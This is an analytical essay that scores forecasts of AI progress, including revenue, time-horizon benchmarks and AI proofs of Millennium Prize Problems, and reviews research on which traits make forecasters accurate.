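The worst forecast was for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median respondent expected $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One reason is that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the true total was about $6.4 billion. The respondents had in effect predicted that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would be about $22 billion from the correct figure. The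 old figure therefore explains less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in one year, which was faster than even these optimists expected.

But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with truly new weapons threats, which seems to have been right. But they also did not expect models to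 give people without expertise meaningful help in creating such weapons, which turned out to be wrong.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Digest's respondents chose to take part because they already followed AI closely. The research project AI Impacts has tried to reach a more typical group by surveying researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its first survey, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 of them and 352 replied. Katja Grace, who led the work, asked about 32 milestones as well as the date of human-level AI. These are some of the milestones with median dates that have now passed:

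| Milestone | Median date | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | about 0.8 |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | about 2024 | True by 2021 | about 0.6 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | True in 2022 | 0.6 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not yet in 2023 | at least 2.3 |
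| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | Not yet in 2023 | at least 1.2 |

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that, overall, the researchers' pace had been "just right". That is fair as an average, but the researchers erred in both directions. AI wrote essays and computer code earlier than they predicted, but they were too optimistic about folding laundry and about Angry Birds, a video game in which players have to judge how objects will fall.

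Later surveys show how quickly these opinions can change. In 2022 the median researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date was 2047. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey also gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system would be able to download a language model and fine-tune it without help by 2028. AI agents can already do this, so the forecast was at least a year too late. The researchers did far worse on unsolved mathematics, where their median date in a December 2024 survey was decades too late.

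### The expert panel and the length of tasks

A survey repeated every year or two can miss most of what happens in between. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who have answered regular surveys since June 2025. They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government tournament in forecasting world events.

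The public expects slower progress than the experts on most questions. To check whether careless answers explained this, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other, so the difference from the experts seems to reflect what the public believes about AI.

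In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the time horizon of the best AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, devised this measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
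2. It has an AI system attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a human needs.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because real work is messier than the test and depends more on knowledge of a particular workplace. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the best 80% horizon in late April was still 1.5 hours.

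The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's medians. The coding question in the last row comes from a survey in late 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May, and rising |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
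| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | under 23% | under 23% | 33% or 53% by the end of 2025 or soon after |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above METR's figure, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it.

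In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to the superforecasters' 3.5 in less than three weeks, so all three groups' forecasts were almost certainly too low. Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the horizon should reach eight hours early in 2027, about a year before the superforecasters predicted, three years before the experts did and ten years before the public did.

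The exact number of hours is less reliable than the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's estimates of human times are systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would be much larger than the difference between 3 and 3.5 hours, though it matters less to whether progress was faster than people expected.

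The panel was even further off on coding. LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of programming contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in November and December 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest ones to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the experts' forecast.

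That score meant solving five of 15 problems, so it is a rough measure of ability, and the problems change over time. Todd puts the figure at 53% for the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. All three groups were therefore too low by either figure. Some of the panel did much better than the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

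Superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, but their time-horizon forecasts in 2026 were slightly more accurate than the experts'. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors, or experts may have an advantage only on some kinds of question.

### Two forecasters who marked their own work

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a few hours because growth might have sped up.

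Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked for METR, did not take that number literally because METR had so few long tasks that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

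Cotra's January forecast looks more accurate than she feared. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her median and well inside her range. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks. At the new doubling rate, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about 50 hours in a year, so the two sets of tasks probably don't measure on the same scale. Cotra may have been right to worry about the pace, but the November figure does not show that her original forecast was much too low.

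In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concluded that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI, while AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. In one of his examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

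Most forecasters also underestimated the use of AI at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. As with the AI Digest survey's revenue question, an outdated starting figure probably contributed. The panel had shown its members an estimate of 2%, but a later version of the same research suggests that the share was already about 4% in November 2024, so a forecast that it would double from 2% amounted to predicting no growth.

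Todd's comparison is useful because he includes his own forecasts, but his examples are not a neutral sample. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so evidence of fast progress supports his view. Most of his examples also concern benchmarks and revenue, where growth was fastest. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so scoring only those questions would make forecasters look accurate.

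His March 2025 article included figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He considers about three of those figures on track and three or four too slow. Of the five formal expert-panel forecasts he reviews, three were within the range he gave and two were much too low.

He traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026 and added only a few hours to the old trend.

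He also misread low benchmark scores. If scores are growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects it to gain two points every year will predict 12% four years later, while someone who expects it to double every year will predict 64%. The doubling can't go on for much longer, because no score can exceed 100%, but if it lasts those four years, the first forecast will be 52 points too low.

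Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His remaining worry is that he overestimated revenue when he predicted that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. He thinks the result will still fall within his range.

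## Who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics?

Todd's worst forecast was about mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and AI solved one in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 as some of the hardest in mathematics and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

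Mathematics is a good test of forecasters because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which leaves little doubt about whether a machine succeeded. But people can still argue about what a forecast meant by "solved", and for the Millennium problems the scores depend heavily on which meaning is used.

### A gold medal at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students. In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out their terms. The developers had to build the system before the contest, and it had to work within set time limits. Christiano gave an 8% chance that a system would win gold on these terms in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave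 at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so if an AI won one, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If none did, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84), because both had expected that result. Christiano later added that people could reasonably change their minds by less, since neither had thought very carefully about the question.

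In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano accepted that he had lost. An existing challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest. Yudkowsky had refused to add that condition, and he would have lost if it had applied.

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Christiano did about as well as the experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 8.6%, and Yudkowsky did better. Both beat the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. A commenter on Christiano's post did better than any of them by giving 30%, which he described as "just an intuition".

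Christiano's 4% forecast for an AI solving the hardest problem held up, since both models failed on that problem in 2025. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but problem 3 counted as the hardest that year under the rule Christiano had set in advance. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder. Christiano had warned that a gold medal might depend on an easy set of problems, and partly for that reason he had given gold 8%, double his figure for the hardest problem. His reasoning was good, but both numbers came from intuition about a field he had never worked in.

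### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is closer to research. Its problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days, although each has a known answer. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then.

The best score reached 94% by September 2026. It passed the experts' forecast for 2030 in about a fifth of the time they had allowed. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and 97% for 2030. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, above Todd's forecast for a year later.

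### What people expected of unsolved problems

Forecasts for unsolved problems were less accurate. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on par with the Millennium problems. The median answer was about 2054, 29 years away. AI did it in less than two years, a timing ratio of about 0.06.

The expert panel expected it sooner. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's survey from August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the public did no worse than the experts here. The experts varied widely in their 2030 forecasts, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

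Users of forecasting websites disagreed too. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median date was August 2035 in the summer of 2025. By June 2026 it had moved to December 2035, even though AI had improved a great deal in between. Fewer than 20 people had answered, so the change may mean little. In November 2025 a larger group of 230 gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium problem, on a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

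The most accurate group forecast came from Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In July 2025 its traders gave a 55% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem between 2025 and 2029, according to *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*

### What AI proved in 2026

**Navier–Stokes, 8 September.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can grow without limit, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one would settle it. OpenAI's system proved two of them. A second AI system then translated the proof into Lean, a language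 that lets computers check mathematics.

In October, OpenAI released 706 other significant results at once, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Mathematicians now call the release "The Drop".

**The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November.** This 1859 conjecture concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Williams describes a Lean proof of 17 million lines, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several checking programs.

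This second solution to a Millennium problem surprised people even after the first. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, a forecast that scores 0.81. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Which forecasts have come true?

| Who and when | What had to happen | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
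|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium rank | Median about 2054 | True in September 2026 |
| Manifold traders, July 2025 | AI produces a formally accepted proof | 55% for 2025–2029 | Proof exists; formal acceptance pending |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Clay Institute reports a solution by AI or with its substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Depends on the institute |
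| Metaculus users, November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | True on a plain reading |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 | Open until a journal publishes |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Somebody solves another Millennium problem by the end of the year | 10% | True in November |

The panel's 2027 forecast shows how much wording can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, explains why he gave only 2%. He took "solved" to mean recognised by the Clay Institute under its prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those rules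 before September 2028.

If Mayland's reading is right, his forecast will score 0.0004, which is almost perfect, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. But the panel's criteria require only credible reports by the institute that somebody has found a solution, and the institute could presumably report that without awarding the prize. If it does so by the end of 2027, the same forecast will score 0.96. The institute might not recognise the solution even by the 2030 deadline, because it took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

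The Riemann proof also may not qualify. When people solve a problem with AI, a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, the specialists could reasonably say that the AI was not needed. Navier–Stokes is a clearer case because OpenAI's system found the proof on its own.

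Whether the AI met Metaculus' requirement to work "independently" is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. This is more like managing a research team than doing the mathematics, but a strict judge might not call the agents independent.

Getting the Riemann proof into a journal may take longer still. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something people cannot understand is not a proof. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but most of the forecasts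 were about whether AI would settle a problem, and the Lean check shows that it did.

### Which reasons failed?

**Slow progress on benchmarks.** Some panel members gave low probabilities because AI was solving fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. Todd also says he didn't expect the benchmark's main scores to rise so fast. Anyone who watched the scores during 2026 could have corrected this underestimate of AI's speed of progress. But it can't fully explain the low forecasts, because superforecasters still gave a 10% probability to another solution after AI had solved Navier–Stokes.

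**The gap between exercises and discovery.** Todd's other reason was that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar point in July 2025. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes him saying that olympiad contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near, but he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

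The gap turned out to be small, as AI scored 94% on FrontierMath and solved Navier–Stokes in the same month. But Navier–Stokes may have needed less invention than forecasters assumed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof to a strategy by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows to make one whose speed grew without limit. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the official problem, an obstacle the AI found a way around.

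One mathematician on the panel had said that AI could apply known techniques but that the results would be very easy for top mathematicians. The first claim may fairly describe the Navier–Stokes proof, but the second was badly wrong. Nobody can tell yet how much Claude had to invent for the Riemann hypothesis. In *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

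Partial results were also a poor guide. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the relevant points obey it, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution, but the full proof came about three months later.

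**The rarity of past solutions.** Many panel members with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions come at random at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one within t years is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rt)

Counting from September 2025, this gives a 9% chance that somebody would solve a problem by the end of 2027 if AI made no difference, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%, so those for 2027 and 2030 were hardly higher. The experts may have reached their numbers in other ways, and some probably lowered them because of the prize rules.

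This premise seems to have failed most badly, because a rate per year is only useful if the amount of work each year stays roughly the same. About 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but no earlier year had anything like this much effort on one problem.

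### Did the closest forecasters have good reasons?

Panel members who gave high probabilities often relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see this within a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution took 20 months, a timing ratio of 1.1 to 1.7, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but it came from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

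His statement was also the biggest influence on Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median superforecaster gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland's better reason was that tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for machines, so the difficulty of these problems for mathematicians was weak evidence of their difficulty for AI. He also considered how his forecast might be wrong, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

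Other optimists on the panel argued that mathematics suits AI because a machine can check the results, and that better language models with tools such as Lean would be enough. These reasons held up best, because agents can try thousands of bad ideas with little loss if a reliable check catches the errors. The same argument is weaker for subjects where checking an answer takes years or depends on opinion.

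Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast, which Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy", in July 2025, and OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof fourteen months later. Todd gives neither a probability nor Schmidt's reasons, so Schmidt's success is weak evidence of skill.

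## What distinguished accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones?

A single success such as Schmidt's can't show what makes a forecaster accurate. Researchers need many forecasters who differ in some trait, and many predictions whose dates have passed. Few studies have both, and most of those concern politics or technology in general. Muehlhauser adds that nearly all studies of long-range forecasting couldn't identify which factor improved accuracy, because they weren't randomised experiments. If forecasters who follow trends do better, the trends may have helped, but these forecasters may also be more careful or have chosen easier subjects.

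Eight explanations are worth testing. They appear here in order of the strength of the evidence, with the best supported first.

### Following measured trends

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time range had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate than forecasts from qualitative ones, but when forecasters had consulted experts, a higher share of the predicted events eventually happened. The paper concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

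The early promises about AI fit this pattern. Turing was right that machines would pass for people in conversation, and Simon that they would win at chess, but both got the dates wrong. Predicting whether something will happen is also easier, because a prediction without a deadline can't be proved wrong.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a similar study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. It extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, verified 435 and analysed 423. A forecast generally counted as a success if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait (a timing ratio between 0.7 and 1.3), so Turing's, at 1.5, would have failed. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treats every forecast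 as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year. That makes sense for an invention, but not for an employment rate, which can rise and fall.

Computing has been unusually predictable. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) examined the 100 technical forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true in time, compared with less than about half in every other field. Business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. Albright attributes this to computing and communication already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967.

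Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at the same forecasts and was less impressed by trend extrapolation. Someone who had projected the pace of change in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Trend extrapolation is therefore easy to recommend in hindsight for the one field where the trend lasted. Even in computing, a forecaster has to choose the right trend, since Moravec's trend in computing power held but humanlike abilities did not arrive with it.

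Simple rules have still done well against human forecasters. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the political experts Tetlock studied did worse than formulas that predicted more of the recent past, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation.

People can also choose the right trend and project it badly, as Todd says he did with low benchmark scores. Because no score can keep doubling, a better model is often the logistic curve, which is S-shaped: it rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%. On this curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor:

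odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Raising a score from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, from 0.0204 (0.02 ÷ 0.98) to 0.0417 (0.04 ÷ 0.96). Multiplying the odds at 10%, which are 0.111, by the same factor gives 0.227, or a score of 18.5%. The two rises therefore increase the odds by the same factor, although the second is about four times as large in percentage points.

Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in one year. These are the scores that three ways of continuing the trend would predict:

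| Years after the 2% score | Straight line | Doubling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | impossible | 75% |

If the score follows the logistic curve, a straight-line forecast is 30 points too low after five years, and a doubling forecast is 22 points too high. Near the top of the scale, the straight-line forecast is too high. If the score rises from 80% to 90% in one year, the straight line reaches 100% a year later, while the logistic curve reaches 95%.

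The logistic curve only helps if progress is steady. On the MATH benchmark, the best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in less than a year, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by nearly 14. The earlier scores alone gave forecasters little reason to expect that.

### A short time range

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer periods, but this may be partly due to the 30% rule, which allows a ten-year forecast to be wrong by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine.

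*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives a fairer test of how accuracy changes with range. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the Brier score (higher is worse) on the nuclear questions and 0.005 on the border questions. Between 5 and 25 years, that adds up to about 0.04 and 0.10, so how much accuracy falls with range depends heavily on the subject.

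Some errors in long-range forecasts come from bad arithmetic. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

The advantage of a short range is less clear in AI, where Simon's ten-year promises have some of the worst timing ratios of all.

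### General forecasting skill

Some people are consistently better than others at predicting world events. Muehlhauser reports that in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier project of Tetlock's, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at choosing the likelier side of a question about a year before it closed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

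This skill has not transferred reliably to AI, where superforecasters did worse than the experts in 2022 and slightly better in 2026.

Superforecasters are identified mostly by their accuracy on questions about politics and economics, where things often stay the same. Muehlhauser says it is often best to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This habit works well for coups and elections, but it worked poorly for the Millennium problems. Some of superforecasters' apparent general skill may therefore be a set of habits that suit slow-changing subjects.

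### Not being committed to one big idea

*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes a study of 28,000 predictions about world affairs by 284 experts. Accuracy did not depend on the experts' political views or on whether they were optimists or pessimists.

Accuracy depended on how the experts reasoned. Tetlock calls experts with one grand theory "hedgehogs" and experts who combine many smaller ideas "foxes." Hedgehogs applied their theory to everything and were very confident, while foxes doubted grand theories and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate and were better at judging their own chances of being right. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, where they were worse than non-specialists who followed the news.

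Several people with poor records on AI look like hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea. Kurzweil applied a theory of accelerating progress to almost everything, and Chomsky ruled out a whole approach to AI because of his theory of language. But some people who did well also look like hedgehogs. Those who believed around 2020 that AI would keep improving rapidly as companies gave it more computing power were relying on one big idea, and they were more accurate than most of the forecasters with balanced views.

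In Tetlock's results, hedgehogs occasionally got the most surprising predictions right, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also made many wild predictions that failed. Predicting the rise of language models may be another of their rare successes.

The evidence from politics is good, but no study has tested whether it applies to AI. To test this, a researcher would have to classify forecasters as foxes or hedgehogs before their predictions came due, because afterwards it would be tempting to label confident forecasters as hedgehogs only if they were wrong.

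### Knowledge of AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, seemed to show that expertise did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive. They had a database of 257 predictions made since 1950 and could reduce 95 of them to a single date, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range. They compared the 62 of these made by supposed experts with the 33 made by non-experts.

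Experts and non-experts both disagreed widely among themselves, often by more than 50 years. Both groups also favoured dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions.

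*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that this comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had taken to mean "expert" recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The "expert" group therefore included laypeople who relied on experts, as well as experts who gave no reasons. Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote about Shakey, counted as an expert.

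AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and entries about other subjects. It also sorted people by what they did. One group was researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Armstrong recalculated how far ahead each group looked:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
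|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, though the last column includes only six futurists and six "others". The difference may come from selection rather than knowledge. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that if only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, its members will be too optimistic on average, even if people's errors were originally random. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) includes a guess that this effect could make a group's median date around two decades earlier.

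The preference for dates about twenty years away remained after the correction. AI Impacts finds little evidence of a bias, and many people may have thought twenty years was the best guess. A sceptic could still say that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important and too far away for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. A related theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

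None of this shows who was accurate. No machine can yet do everything people can, so any of the groups could still prove the most accurate on the predictions of human-level AI that remain open.

Studies of resolved forecasts give mixed results on whether expertise improves accuracy. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the specific subject made no difference. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists in nuclear weapons were more accurate on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both comparisons involve few people, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

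Experts on AI have an equally mixed record, since they beat superforecasters on benchmarks in 2022 but were decades too late about unsolved mathematics.

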